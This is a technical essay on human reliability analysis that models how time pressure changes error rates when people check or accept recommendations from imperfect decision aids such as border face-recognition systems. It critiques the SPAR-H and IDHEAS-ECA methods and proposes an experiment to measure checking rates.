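Suppose a task has two possible answers, such as "same person" and "different people". An aid recommends one, and the person either accepts it or checks it first. Let a be the chance that the advice is right, and v the chance that the person checks it. Let d be the chance that checking leads the person to reject the advice when it is wrong, and f the chance that checking leads them to reject it when it is right.

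If the advice is right, the person can only go wrong by checking it and then rejecting it, which has probability v × f. If the advice is wrong, the person goes wrong unless they check it and catch the mistake, so the probability of error is 1 − v × d. Weighting the two by how often each happens gives

error = a × v × f + (1 − a) × (1 − v × d)

The same formula can be rearranged to show what checking contributes:

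error = (1 − a) + v × [a × f − (1 − a) × d]

Someone who never checks makes exactly the aid's own errors, 1 − a. On average, each check adds a × f errors by spoiling good advice and removes (1 − a) × d errors by catching bad advice. Less checking therefore raises the error rate only if (1 − a) × d is greater than a × f. The two are equal when

a = d / (d + f)

which is the break-even reliability. It doesn't depend on v, so it is the same for someone who checks nearly everything and someone who checks hardly anything. The officer who is right about 80 travellers in 100 when working alone, and whose mistakes are independent of the system's, has d = 0.8 and f = 0.2, which gives the break-even of 80 per cent in the simplified case.

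Checking can create more errors than it catches, because most of the recommendations that people check are right. If an aid is right 95 per cent of the time, 100 checks will cover about 95 correct recommendations and 5 wrong ones. If the chance of catching a wrong recommendation (d) is 0.6 and the chance of rejecting a correct one (f) is 0.1, the checks catch 3 errors and create 9 or 10 new ones.

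*Modeling AI Overreliance as a Complex Adaptive System* (Biswas, 2026) simulates people who can solve a task alone, accept an AI's answer or verify it. In that model, verifying never turns a right answer into a wrong one, so f is zero and the break-even reliability is 100 per cent. Checking less therefore always increases errors, unless the aid is perfect.

At the other extreme, a person may be as likely to reject good advice as bad. Then d equals f and the break-even reliability is 50 per cent, so this person does best to accept every recommendation from any aid that is right more than half the time. Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2025), in *AI Reliance & Decision Quality*, prove the same result in a different way. In their example the AI is right 70 per cent of the time, and a person who follows 70 per cent of its recommendations without being able to tell good from bad is right only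 58 per cent of the time.

### A good aid and a poor one

The following numbers are illustrative, and no experiment has measured them together. Suppose a check catches 60 per cent of wrong advice (d = 0.6) and wrongly rejects 10 per cent of right advice (f = 0.1). With enough time, people check 90 per cent of recommendations. Under time pressure they check 30 per cent, and d and f stay the same.

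| | Error probability, enough time | Error probability, time pressure | Multiplier for time |
|---|---|---|---|
| When the advice is right | 0.09 | 0.03 | × 0.33 |
| When the advice is wrong | 0.46 | 0.82 | × 1.78 |
| All cases, aid 99% reliable | 0.094 | 0.038 | × 0.40 |
| All cases, aid 95% reliable | 0.109 | 0.070 | × 0.64 |
| All cases, aid 85.7% reliable | 0.143 | 0.143 | × 1 |
| All cases, aid 70% reliable | 0.201 | 0.267 | × 1.33 |
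| All cases, aid 60% reliable | 0.238 | 0.346 | × 1.45 |

The people in every row are equally hurried and change their behaviour in the same way, but the multiplier ranges from 0.33 to 1.78. Time pressure lowers the total error rate when the aid is more than 85.7 per cent reliable and raises it when the aid is less reliable than that.

Total errors can fall while the dangerous ones rise. In 1,000 cases with the 95 per cent aid, the queue reduces wrongful rejections from about 86 to about 29 but raises the number of wrong recommendations that people accept from 23 to 41. A check would have missed 20 of these with or without the queue, so the errors that people could have caught rise from 3 to 21. Depending on which errors the analyst counts, the queue therefore cuts them by about a third, nearly doubles them or multiplies them by seven.

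The rate of agreement wouldn't show whether errors rise or fall. It rises from 89 to 96 per cent with the 95 per cent aid, where errors fall, and from 78 to 93 per cent with the 70 per cent aid, where errors rise. Schoeffer and colleagues make the related point that people can reach the same final accuracy with very different rates of agreement. If an AI is right 70 per cent of the time, people who are also right in 70 per cent of cases may have followed anything from 40 to 100 per cent of its advice.

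### When hurried people also check badly

The calculation so far assumes that hurried people check less often but just as accurately. In practice, their checks are probably less accurate too. Hua and colleagues cite a study in which both novices and professional facial examiners matched faces less accurately when they saw them for 2 seconds instead of 30. Suppose that a hurried check catches only 40 per cent of wrong advice and rejects 20 per cent of right advice.

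| | Error probability, aid 95% reliable | Error probability, aid 70% reliable |
|---|---|---|
| Enough time | 0.109 | 0.201 |
| Checks less often | 0.070 (× 0.64) | 0.267 (× 1.33) |
| Checks as often, but badly | 0.203 (× 1.87) | 0.318 (× 1.58) |
| Checks less often and badly | 0.101 (× 0.93) | 0.306 (× 1.52) |

Checking badly raises the error rate with both aids, and proportionally more with the more accurate one, because a careless check there mostly turns correct advice into errors. With the 95 per cent aid, people who check less often avoid nearly all of that increase. If time pressure makes people check both worse and less often, it lowers the total error rate only when the aid is right more than 93.3 per cent of the time.

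With worse checks the break-even reliability falls to 66.7 per cent, so hurried people using the 70 per cent aid would make slightly fewer errors by accepting everything (0.300) than by checking three recommendations in ten (0.306). If a supervisor noticed the errors and ordered them to go back to checking nine in ten, the error rate would rise to 0.318. Giving them back their time would lower it to 0.201.

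### Why a multiplier of 10 or 11 does not fit

When the advice is wrong, the error probability with enough time is already 0.46. Multiplying it by 10 gives 4.6 and by 11 gives 5.06, but a probability cannot exceed 1, so the multiplier can be at most about 2.2.

SPAR-H's correction formula deals with part of the problem. With a base rate of 0.46 and a multiplier of 10, it gives 0.89, which is close to the 0.82 in the example and closer to the 0.88 that results if hurried people also check badly. So when the advice is wrong, multiplying the odds of error by 10 is about right, at least with these inputs.

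When the advice is right, SPAR-H's estimate is far too high. The plain product is 0.09 × 10 = 0.9 and the corrected value is 0.50, while the example gives 0.03, because a hurried officer who stops checking a good system makes fewer of these mistakes. Right advice makes up most cases with any aid worth using, so this overestimate dominates the total. For the 95 per cent aid, SPAR-H would give a corrected total of 0.55, while the example gives 0.070.

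A smaller multiplier, such as the 1.7 found in luggage screening, would be about right for wrong advice but too high for all the totals in the first table. No fixed multiplier can get the direction right for every aid, because time pressure lowers the total error probability with a good aid and raises it with a poor one.

### How the pattern compares with the experiments

Rice and colleagues found the same reversal as in the first table. Hurried people did better with a highly reliable aid and worse with an unreliable one. This supports the direction of the effect but cannot show whether the switch happens near 86 per cent, because an experiment with one good aid and one poor one can only place the switch somewhere between their reliabilities.

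The experiment with alien patients gives a rough check on the size of the effect. When the advice came with the puzzle, the timers cut the share of bad advice that people avoided by about 30 per cent. In the example, v falls by two-thirds. If it falls by 30 per cent instead, from 0.9 to 0.63, the formula gives a multiplier of 1.20 for an aid that is right 60 per cent of the time. In the experiment, the points that people lost rose by a factor of 1.13. The two figures agree only loosely, because the puzzles had five possible answers and gave half-marks for the second-best one, but the example's drop in checking is probably too steep for a mild deadline.

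In the luggage-screening experiment, people short of time still searched the bags, but more hastily. With an aid that is 85 per cent reliable, the "checks as often, but badly" case gives a multiplier of 1.7, the same as in the experiment. The match is partly luck, because the experiment's figure includes bags that people judged without the aid.

The face matching experiment suggests the same conclusion. The system was right 92.3 per cent of the time, so if shorter viewing time had only made participants skip checks, the error rate should have fallen to about 0.77 times its former level. Instead, errors rose slightly. Participants could not skip the check, though, because they saw the faces and gave an answer before the advice appeared.

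The pathologists' results fit the formula least well. Their AI model was accurate for only about half of the images, so the formula gives a multiplier of about 1.5 for skipped checks, and a higher one if the checks also get worse. Rosbach and colleagues found no significant effect of time pressure on the size of the experts' errors (p = 0.19) and no significant interaction between time pressure and the AI (p = 0.46). Perhaps the countdown barely changed v, since nobody can estimate the share of tumour cells without looking at the image, and the experts may have looked with or without a clock. With 28 experts, the test could also have missed a moderate effect.

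Van Rossum's small experiment suggests that v may not fall equally for all aids. If hurried people become less wary of a poor aid but follow a good one no more closely, they drop checks mainly on the poor aid, where checks are useful. The multiplier for time would then be about 1 for the good aid and above 1 for the poor one, and the gain from time pressure would disappear.

### An aid that is worse than none

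The best-known estimate of how reliable an aid must be to help is lower than 86 per cent. Wickens and Dixon (2007) collected 35 comparisons, from 16 studies, of people doing a task with and without an imperfect aid. They gave each comparison a score, usually 1 if the aid significantly improved performance, 0 if it made no significant difference and −1 if it made performance worse. A straight line fitted to the scores crossed zero at a reliability of 70 per cent, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 63 to 77. Below that level, an aid was more likely to harm performance than to improve it.

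Rein, Masalonis and colleagues (2012) repeated the analysis in *Separation Management*, a report for the US Federal Aviation Administration, to decide whether a system that predicts conflicts between aircraft was accurate enough to show to more controllers. They used 34 comparisons from 12 studies and measured the size of each difference, not only whether it was statistically significant. Their line crossed zero at 65 per cent reliability, but the confidence interval ran from 39 to 72 per cent, and reliability explained only about a quarter of the variation in the results.

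They also warned that few studies had found harm from an aid, with only 5 of the 16 that Wickens and Dixon used reporting a significant effect of this kind. All the negative results in the set they compiled themselves came from two studies by the same research group on very similar tasks. Without those two studies, they could not have estimated a crossing point. An analyst should therefore treat "70 per cent" as a rough guide, drawn mainly from people who were flying a simulated aircraft or drone while doing other things.

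The figure also comes from Wickens and Dixon's comparison of having an aid with having none, whereas the break-even reliability compares checking an aid more with checking it less.

The example can show both thresholds for the same person. Suppose that someone working alone with enough time is right in 80 per cent of cases. With the aid and enough time, their error probability is 0.46 − 0.37 × a, which is below 0.20 if the aid's reliability, a, is above 70.3 per cent. This threshold is close to the published estimate only by coincidence, because the inputs are invented. When the aid's reliability is between 70.3 and 85.7 per cent, it is therefore worth having, but people who check it less make more errors.

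An aid that is right 80 per cent of the time is in this range. With plenty of time, a person makes 20 errors in 100 when working alone and 16 with the aid. In a hurry, they make 19 with the aid, which is still slightly better than working alone with plenty of time. The 70 per cent figure would therefore be a good reason to buy this aid, but a manager would be wrong to treat it as the level above which staff can safely stop checking.

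According to *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect*, people depend less on an aid as it becomes less reliable, but below a reliability of about 75 per cent they may still depend on it when they would do better to ignore it.

### More than two answers

In a two-answer task, someone who catches a wrong recommendation has found the right answer, but a doctor who sees that the suggested drug is wrong still has to choose another and may choose badly. If c is the chance of finding the right answer after catching a wrong one, a check removes only (1 − a) × d × c errors, and the break-even reliability becomes d × c / (d × c + f). With c = 0.5 and the other inputs unchanged, the break-even reliability drops from 85.7 to 75 per cent. The multiplier for the 70 per cent aid falls from 1.33 to 1.04, because the checks that people skipped would have corrected fewer mistakes. In Biswas, simulated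 users who detect a wrong answer then have to solve the task themselves, so they can also fail at this second step.

### Mistakes that cost more than others

The formula gives every error equal weight. Suppose instead that accepting wrong advice does k times as much harm as rejecting right advice. The break-even reliability is then k × d / (k × d + f). For k = 10, this is 98.4 per cent, and with the 95 per cent reliable aid, time pressure cuts errors by 36 per cent but raises total harm by 39 per cent.

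At a border, the harm from a mistake depends on the traveller, not on whether the system or the officer made it. An impostor gets through if the officer accepts a wrong "same person" or rejects a right "different people". The calculation therefore needs separate reliability figures for impostors and genuine travellers. If the system is right about 95 per cent of all travellers but only 70 per cent of impostors, the row for the 70 per cent aid applies to impostors. A queue then raises the rate of missed impostors by a third, while the total error rate falls.

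The cost of a mistake should also affect how much people check. In Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2020), in *Is the Most Accurate AI the Best Teammate?*, a person earns one point for a right decision, loses β points for a wrong one and pays a cost λ for solving the task alone. A rational person accepts the AI's recommendation if the AI's confidence is at least

own accuracy − λ / (1 + β)

For someone who is right 90 per cent of the time, with a penalty for mistakes of β = 1 and a burden of effort of λ = 0.1, the threshold is 85 per cent. If a queue triples the burden of effort, the threshold falls to 75 per cent, and the person accepts advice that is less likely to be right. Raising the penalty for a mistake from 1 to 5 brings the threshold back to 85 per cent. So if the penalty is high enough, a sensible person in a hurry checks as much as one with plenty of time and less at stake.

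The value of v may also differ between right and wrong advice, because people can see which recommendations are most doubtful if the aid reports its confidence, and hurried people can drop the other checks first. Suppose hurried people with the 70 per cent aid still check three recommendations in ten, but these include 65 per cent of the wrong ones and 15 per cent of the right ones. If each check is as good as before, the error rate is 0.194, slightly below the 0.201 for people who have time to check nine in ten. Making the same number of checks at random gives 0.267.

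### Advice that fails on the hardest cases

Bansal and colleagues treat people as equally accurate on every case, and the worked example uses one value of d, which is a similar simplification. But aids often fail on the cases that people also find hard. In Biswas's simulation, harder tasks lower both the AI's accuracy and the chance that a person notices a wrong answer.

An analyst who measures d on ordinary cases would then overestimate it. If people catch 60 per cent of the random errors planted in a test, but only 20 per cent of the errors that the real aid makes, the break-even reliability falls to 66.7 per cent. With the aid that is 70 per cent reliable, the error rate is 0.309 with enough time and 0.303 in a hurry, a multiplier of 0.98. Time pressure seems to do no harm here only because people catch so few of the aid's errors even with enough time.

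The chance of checking can also depend on what colleagues do. In some of Biswas's simulations, people saw how often their peers accepted AI answers without verifying them and became more inclined to do the same. This raised overreliance from about 0.30 to 0.51, on a measure that weights each unverified answer by how wrong it was. Nobody has tested whether real staff do this, but if a long queue leads a few officers to stop comparing faces, the others may follow. That would lower v more than an experiment on people working alone would predict.

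## Ways to build the interaction into a reliability analysis

If the effect of a time shortage depends on the quality of the advice, a reliability analyst can include this in an estimate by splitting the event into cases of right and wrong advice, counting the time spent checking the advice as part of the time required, replacing the separate factors with one table, or using the form of IDHEAS-ECA, the US nuclear regulator's newer method.

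### Splitting the event

An analysis of the border desk might contain one failure, "the officer makes the wrong decision". The analyst can replace it with two: the officer rejects a right recommendation, or accepts a wrong one. Each has its own error rate and its own multipliers for time and stress. With time alone, the total is

error = a × E₁ × T₁ + (1 − a) × E₂ × T₂

where a is the advice reliability, E₁ and E₂ are the error rates for right and wrong advice when there is enough time, and T₁ and T₂ are the time multipliers. In the worked example, T₁ was 0.33 and T₂ was 1.78.

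This separates wrongful rejections from missed impostors, which cause different kinds of harm. It also makes the estimate easy to update. If the supplier improves the system from 95 to 97 per cent reliability, the analyst changes only a, and the estimate for a hurried officer falls from 0.070 to 0.054. That holds only if officers treat the improved system as they did the old one. If they notice the improvement and check less, E₂ also rises.

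The analyst needs to know how often the aid is wrong and how people respond to its mistakes, with and without time pressure. The responses are hard to measure because a good aid makes few mistakes.

A regulator may also object to a multiplier below 1. Baweja and colleagues interviewed a developer of NARA, a version of HEART for nuclear plants, whose team spent a couple of years trying to give credit for conditions that improve performance. The team found no consistent benefit and called this the "John Wayne effect", because John Wayne might not be on shift. An analyst who shares this worry can set T₁ to 1. The estimate for a hurried officer with the 95 per cent aid then rises from 0.070 to 0.127, still far below the 0.55 from SPAR-H's corrected multiplication.

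When asked whether some factors need different mathematics, the same developer said that the team might change the structure of the risk model instead. Splitting the event is one way to change that structure.

### Counting the check in the time required

Suppose an officer has 12 seconds for each traveller. Accepting the system's answer takes 4 seconds, and comparing the faces before answering takes 15 on average. If the task is only to give an answer, the officer has three times as long as necessary. If the task is to check and then answer, the officer is three seconds short. In SPAR-H, an analyst would use a multiplier of 1 in the first case. In the second case, the time lies between "nominal" and "barely adequate", and a cautious analyst would use 10.

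Small differences in how task time is defined can matter even for well-studied tasks. *Integrated Human Event Analysis System for Human Reliability Data (IDHEAS-DATA)*, a draft collection of error data for the NRC by Xing, Chang and DeJesus Segarra, describes a published table in which the steps for isolating a leaking steam generator add up to about 5.5 minutes. Other studies gave 16 to 20 minutes. The table left out the time between steps, and the average rose to 13.8 minutes when that time was included.

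The analyst can calculate how often a check fits into the time available instead of choosing one definition. If checking times are normally distributed with a mean of 15 seconds and a standard deviation of 5, about 27 per cent of checks fit into 12 seconds and 92 per cent fit into 22. If officers check whenever they have time and otherwise accept the recommendation, these percentages are the values of v, the chance of checking, in the error formula. Assuming checks are as accurate as before, cutting the time from 22 to 12 seconds lowers the error rate from 0.110 to 0.068 when the aid is right 95 per cent of the time, but raises it from 0.199 to 0.270 when the aid is right 70 per cent of the time.

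The analyst should not count an unfinished check as a failure, because an officer who has no time to check can still accept the recommendation, and will be right whenever the system is. Several of the developers whom Baweja and colleagues interviewed said that a lack of time overrides every other factor because it practically guarantees failure. That is true when the task is an action that must be completed, such as closing a valve.

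This approach needs less error data than the others, because an observer can time how long staff take to accept a recommendation and to check one. The observer should include doubtful cases, because poor information can also lengthen a check. In a benchmark study that Xing and colleagues cite, 14 crews took an average of 15.9 minutes to isolate a leaking steam generator in a simple scenario, and 26.9 minutes when a steam line also broke and some radiation readings failed.

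The main weakness is the assumption that people check whenever they have time. The insurance doctors who signed denials in batches might not have opened more files with more time. The luggage screeners with five seconds searched faster rather than skipping the search. A developer of the CREAM method told Baweja and colleagues that people also act on the time they think they have. Xing and colleagues add that training that rewards quick answers can make people feel hurried when they have plenty of time.

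### One table for time and advice quality

An analyst can also replace the factors for time and advice quality with a table and look up the combination that applies. The table below uses the error formula and the checking times from the border example, with a check that catches 60 per cent of wrong advice and rejects 10 per cent of right advice.

| Time per traveller | Share of cases checked | Error rate, 95% aid | Error rate, 85% aid | Error rate, 70% aid |
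|---|---|---|---|---|
| 22 seconds | 92% | 0.110 | 0.145 | 0.199 |
| 15 seconds | 50% | 0.083 | 0.148 | 0.245 |
| 12 seconds | 27% | 0.068 | 0.149 | 0.270 |
| 9 seconds | 12% | 0.057 | 0.149 | 0.287 |

Less time lowers the error rate in one column, raises it in another and barely changes it in the third. The figures are calculated, and a table for real use would need measured ones.

Researchers have measured such tables for other pairs of conditions. In an experiment recorded by Xing and colleagues, pilots read aircraft dials at different levels of brightness and acceleration. In the brightest light, they misread 7 per cent of dials at both twice and four times the force of gravity. At a thousandth of that brightness, they misread 20 per cent at the lower acceleration and 45 per cent at the higher one. The multiplier for acceleration was therefore 1 in bright light and more than 2 in dim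 light. Xing and colleagues call this pattern "gating" and say it is more common with three factors, including the completeness and reliability of information. A deadline might similarly do little harm when the advice is good and much more when it is poor.

A table can represent any pattern, including a deadline that helps with one aid and harms with another, but every cell needs its own data. To estimate an error rate of about 5 per cent to within 2 percentage points, researchers need roughly 460 independent decisions per cell, or about 5,500 for the 12 cells above. They would need far more for trained staff who err once in 1,000 cases. Extending the table to all eight SPAR-H factors, with three levels each, would produce 6,561 combinations. The analyst therefore has to keep the table small and multiply by the other factors as before.

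A table of total errors also does not show which kind of error people make. If a missed impostor matters more than a delayed traveller, the analyst needs a separate table for each kind of error.

### The form used in IDHEAS-ECA

*A Comprehensive Review of Human Error in Risk-Informed Decision Making* (2025) reviews human reliability analysis and AI together. Among the methods engineers already use, IDHEAS-ECA gives information quality a more central role than SPAR-H or HEART does. Xing, Chang and DeJesus Segarra (2022) set out the method for the NRC in *Integrated Human Event Analysis System for Event and Condition Assessment (IDHEAS-ECA)*.

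The analyst first breaks a task into five mental functions: detecting information, understanding it, deciding, acting and coordinating between teams. Each function can fail. Three factors set the base error rate for each failure: how available and reliable the information is, how familiar the situation is, and how complex the task is. Another 17 factors, including time pressure, stress and multitasking, modify the base rate. Baweja and colleagues give the equation as

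error = [1 − (1 − B₁)(1 − B₂)(1 − B₃)] × [1 + (W₁ − 1) + (W₂ − 1) + …] / R

where the Bs are the base rates, the Ws are the weights of the modifying factors, and R allows for the chance that people notice and correct the error. If unreliable information gives a base rate of 0.1 and complexity gives one of 0.2, the first bracket is 1 − 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.28. If time pressure has a weight of 3 and multitasking a weight of 4, the second bracket is 1 + 2 + 3 = 6. Multiplying the two weights would give 12.

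The analyst combines the failures into one probability, P_c, and separately estimates P_t, the chance that the task takes longer than the time available. According to the NRC, the overall error probability is 1 − (1 − P_c)(1 − P_t).

In this form, time pressure adds more percentage points of error when the advice is poor. Suppose the base rate is 0.11 with a 95 per cent aid and 0.20 with a 70 per cent aid, and time pressure has a weight of 2. The estimates rise to 0.22 and 0.40, increases of 11 and 20 points. But both estimates double, and the one for the better aid moves in the wrong direction, because its error rate in the worked example fell from 0.11 to 0.07 under time pressure.

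No choice of weights can produce that fall, because the NRC defines the features of a modifying factor as things that make an error more likely. Every weight is therefore at least 1, and the second bracket can't drop below 1. R can lower the estimate, but it represents the correction of errors, so using it for an officer who accepts good advice would credit the officer with corrections that never happened.

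The data behind the method include cases in which pressure helps. Xing and colleagues report that time pressure reduced errors by 10 to 20 per cent in some practised physical tasks, and that error rates under distraction ranged from 0.8 to 2 times the normal rate. They found that time pressure and stress multiplied errors by 1.2 to 2 when people had to detect something, and by 1.5 to 7 when they had to understand a situation or decide. The multiplier of 1.7 from luggage screening falls within the first range, whereas SPAR-H's multiplier of 10 is above both. Doing several tasks at once multiplied errors by 10 to 40, so having to watch a row of machines as well may increase a border officer's errors more than time pressure does. These ranges are rough because other conditions also varied in the studies.

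Analysts using IDHEAS-ECA also have to decide what the task includes. If they count the 15-second check as required and the officer has 12 seconds, P_t is 0.73. The method would then put the officer's overall error probability at 0.73 or higher, even with an aid that is right 95 times in 100.

Some estimates also exceed 1. Baweja and colleagues tried the three most severe weights for each kind of failure with 3,671 combinations of base rates. According to the appendix to their report, 2 per cent of the results for team coordination and 86 per cent of those for understanding were above 1, and the highest was 48. In the main text, the share ranges from only 1 to nearly 50 per cent. Baweja and colleagues recommend an S-shaped correction that keeps the estimates in the same order.

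IDHEAS-ECA would fit much better if the analyst first split the event into right and wrong advice and used the method only for wrong advice. In that case, unreliable information gives a high base error rate and a shortage of time can only raise it, as in the worked example.

### Whether to add or multiply

IDHEAS-ECA adds the weights of its modifying factors, while SPAR-H and HEART multiply them. For the officer with barely adequate time and high stress, multiplying gave an error probability of 0.2. Adding the amounts by which the multipliers exceed 1 gives 0.01 × (1 + 9 + 1) = 0.11.

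The developers Baweja and colleagues interviewed multiplied the effects of factors mostly out of convention, though some also liked the higher, more cautious estimates. The HEART developer said there was no evidence that factors together do more harm than the sum of their separate effects, but the NARA developer had seen cases in which they did.

The published studies mostly support adding the effects of separate conditions rather than multiplying them. Xing and colleagues identified more than 200 papers that measured two or more conditions separately and together. In most of the data they examined, the sum of the separate effects predicted the joint effect, and multiplying overestimated it. They also cite Liu and Liu, who found from 31 papers that the typical additive estimate did not differ significantly from the measured effect, while the typical multiplied estimate was too high. Other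 reviews reached similar conclusions about heat and noise, and Broadbent found that noise and lack of sleep partly cancel each other out.

But these pairs of conditions are unlike time and advice quality. A closer comparison is an experiment in which 120 students solved geometric analogies, also recorded by Xing and colleagues. Checking doubtful advice is more like solving a puzzle than like working in a hot room. The students' error rates were:

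| | Easy puzzles | Hard puzzles |
|---|---|---|
| Relaxed | 1.2% | 8.3% |
| Under time pressure | 4.6% | 37.5% |

Adding the separate increases from difficulty and time pressure gives a predicted error rate of 11.7 per cent for hard puzzles under time pressure, and multiplying them gives 31.8 per cent. The measured rate was higher than both. Xing and colleagues note that two factors do more harm together than the sum of their separate effects when both use the same limited mental capacity and one of them already uses nearly all of it.

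Baweja and colleagues say that independent factors should be added and that multiplying may suit factors that depend on one another. But multiplying also assumes a kind of independence, and under either rule a time factor above 1 raises the error estimate for every aid. Choosing between the rules would therefore change the size of the estimate for a hurried officer with a good system, but it would not correct the mistaken assumption that hurry must increase errors.

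### Factors that occur together

Most of the interviewed developers believed that factors depend on one another. This could mean that factors such as time shortage and stress often occur together, or that one changes the effect of the other. The evidence from nuclear plants is mostly about factors occurring together.

Park, Jung and Kim (2019), in *Inter-relationships between performance shaping factors for human reliability analysis*, examined 222 reports of unplanned reactor shutdowns and similar events in South Korea. Operators had made errors in 64 of them. For each report, they recorded which SPAR-H factors had contributed. The strongest correlation was between time and stress (0.651), followed by the one between procedures and training (0.646).

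The published correlations match a calculation over all 222 reports, including 158 without operator errors, for which every factor scored zero. Those zeros raise the correlations. Among the 64 events with errors, the correlation between procedures and training would be only about 0.12, but that between time and stress would still be about 0.60. Time contributed to ten of these events, and stress to seven of the same ten. This overlap is a good reason not to apply full multipliers for both time and stress, but the evidence comes from a handful of accidents.

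In a second test, six crews of licensed operators each completed six simulator scenarios. The correlation between available time and workload was only 0.053. The product of the SPAR-H multipliers had almost no correlation with the crews' error rates (0.085), while a formula based on groups of related factors had a correlation of 0.530.

The comparison by Park and colleagues is weaker evidence against SPAR-H than it looks. They tested their formula on the same 36 runs they used to fit it, and the formula included workload and two other measures that they left out of the SPAR-H product. Only one of the runs had insufficient time, so the experiment could hardly test the multiplier for a time shortage.

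Park and colleagues compare their groups with earlier ones. Boring analysed 82 American incident reports and put time, stress, complexity, training and fitness for duty in one group. In a 2009 dissertation, Groth built a model from data that sorted nine factors into four "error contexts", one of which combines training, teamwork, mental load and complexity. Groth and Swiler later turned SPAR-H into a Bayesian network, which links factors through tables of conditional probabilities. Such a network could include the table of time against advice quality as part of a larger model.

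An analyst could use these groups to merge time and stress into one factor and avoid counting the same time shortage twice. The analyst can't use them to estimate how advice quality changes the effect of time, because the researchers did not record whether people received right or wrong recommendations.

### The case for leaving the factors separate

Separate factors are simple because an analyst can rate time without knowing anything about the aid, and another analyst can follow the reasoning. Each additional table or branch is another point on which two analysts can disagree.

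Data for anything better are also scarce. The NARA team looked for links between factors in limited data and in sessions with experts, and found no robust pattern. Another specialist told Baweja and colleagues that the risk calculations for a whole plant can tolerate large uncertainties, so treating the factors as independent will probably give reasonable results if the base rates are reasonable. Many human errors also contribute little to the overall risk, and a rough estimate is enough to screen them out.

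The last argument depends on the rough estimate being too high. An analyst can test this for a decision aid by considering an officer who accepts every recommendation. That officer's error rate is the same as the aid's, 1 − a, so the test needs no assumptions about how people check recommendations.

With barely adequate time and otherwise normal conditions, SPAR-H gives 0.1 for a diagnosis. If the aid is right 95 per cent of the time, an officer who accepts everything makes half that many errors, so the estimate is too cautious. It is ten times too high for an aid that is right 99 per cent of the time. But with a 70 per cent aid, such an officer errs in 30 per cent of cases, three times the SPAR-H estimate. (Officers who keep checking and often reject good advice can do worse than the aid, so an estimate above 1 − a is not always too high.)

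The estimated error probability for an officer with enough time can be too low even with a good aid. SPAR-H gives 0.01 in normal conditions. With an aid that is right 95 per cent of the time, an officer would have to catch at least four out of five wrong recommendations and never reject a right one to match that figure. In the prescribing experiment, participants followed wrong advice more than half the time.

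Separate factors therefore give a usable first estimate when a hurried person has an excellent aid and the analyst only wants to know whether the error could matter. They are not suitable for a poor aid, or for any aid whose mistakes could lead to an accident. Before dismissing such an error, the analyst should at least compare the estimate with 1 − a for the dangerous cases (impostors, in the border example).

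The argument about agreement between analysts is weaker than it appears. An analyst has to judge whether a display is "good" or "poor", but can count how often a face recognition system is right, so two analysts with the same records should get nearly the same figure. They might still disagree about how often officers check its results until somebody measures that.

### An experiment to supply the numbers

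Baweja and colleagues recommend experiments that vary three factors at once. Time, stress and advice quality would be suitable. Rice and colleagues have already varied time and reliability together, as has van Rossum, but neither experiment gives an analyst separate numbers for how often people check and how well they do it.

Researchers could start with three time limits and three aids that are correct in 70, 85 and 95 per cent of cases. They should set the limits at 150, 100 and 67 per cent of the time each person needs to check a case, which would put slow and fast people under similar pressure. The shortest limit would then match SPAR-H's "barely adequate" level. Each group should work under only one limit, because people who have learned to hurry keep doing so.

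Participants would see the recommendation on the screen but have to click to see the evidence, so the researchers could record whether they checked it without asking for a first answer. The aid's mistakes should be real, since people may catch planted errors more easily.

| What the researchers record | What the analyst gets |
|---|---|
| Whether people open the evidence before answering | The share of recommendations they check, separately for right and wrong advice |
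| How often people who looked reject wrong advice | The chance that a check catches a mistake |
| How often people who looked reject right advice | The chance that a check spoils a correct answer |
| Seconds taken to accept and to check | The time required for each |
| Answers to similar cases without the aid | How much the deadline worsens people's own judgement |

The number of wrong recommendations determines the size of the experiment. Suppose hurried people accept 64 per cent of them and others accept 46 per cent. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting this difference, researchers would need about 120 wrong recommendations in each group if all the answers were independent. But one person's answers tend to resemble each other. If each person sees eight wrong recommendations, and the correlation between answers from the same person is 0.3, each group needs about 47 people, or about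 420 across the nine groups.

With the aid that is right 95 per cent of the time, it takes 160 cases to include eight wrong recommendations. At 15 seconds each, the cases take 40 minutes, and people in the flight simulator had become complacent within that time. Testing whether the deadline's effect differs between two aids would take at least twice as many people in each group, even if the difference were as large as the effect itself.

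Researchers could then test the effect of stress, using only the longest and shortest time limits and the best and worst aids. Half of the participants would go through the Trier Social Stress Test and the other half through the version without an audience. This would take eight more groups, or about 380 people.

Few airports or power plants could spare hundreds of staff, so most participants would be novices. Their error rates would be higher than those of trained officers and their multipliers probably lower, as the air traffic control figures suggested. The researchers should therefore report changes in odds, then repeat the shortest and longest time limits with a few dozen working officers to check whether the changes are the same.
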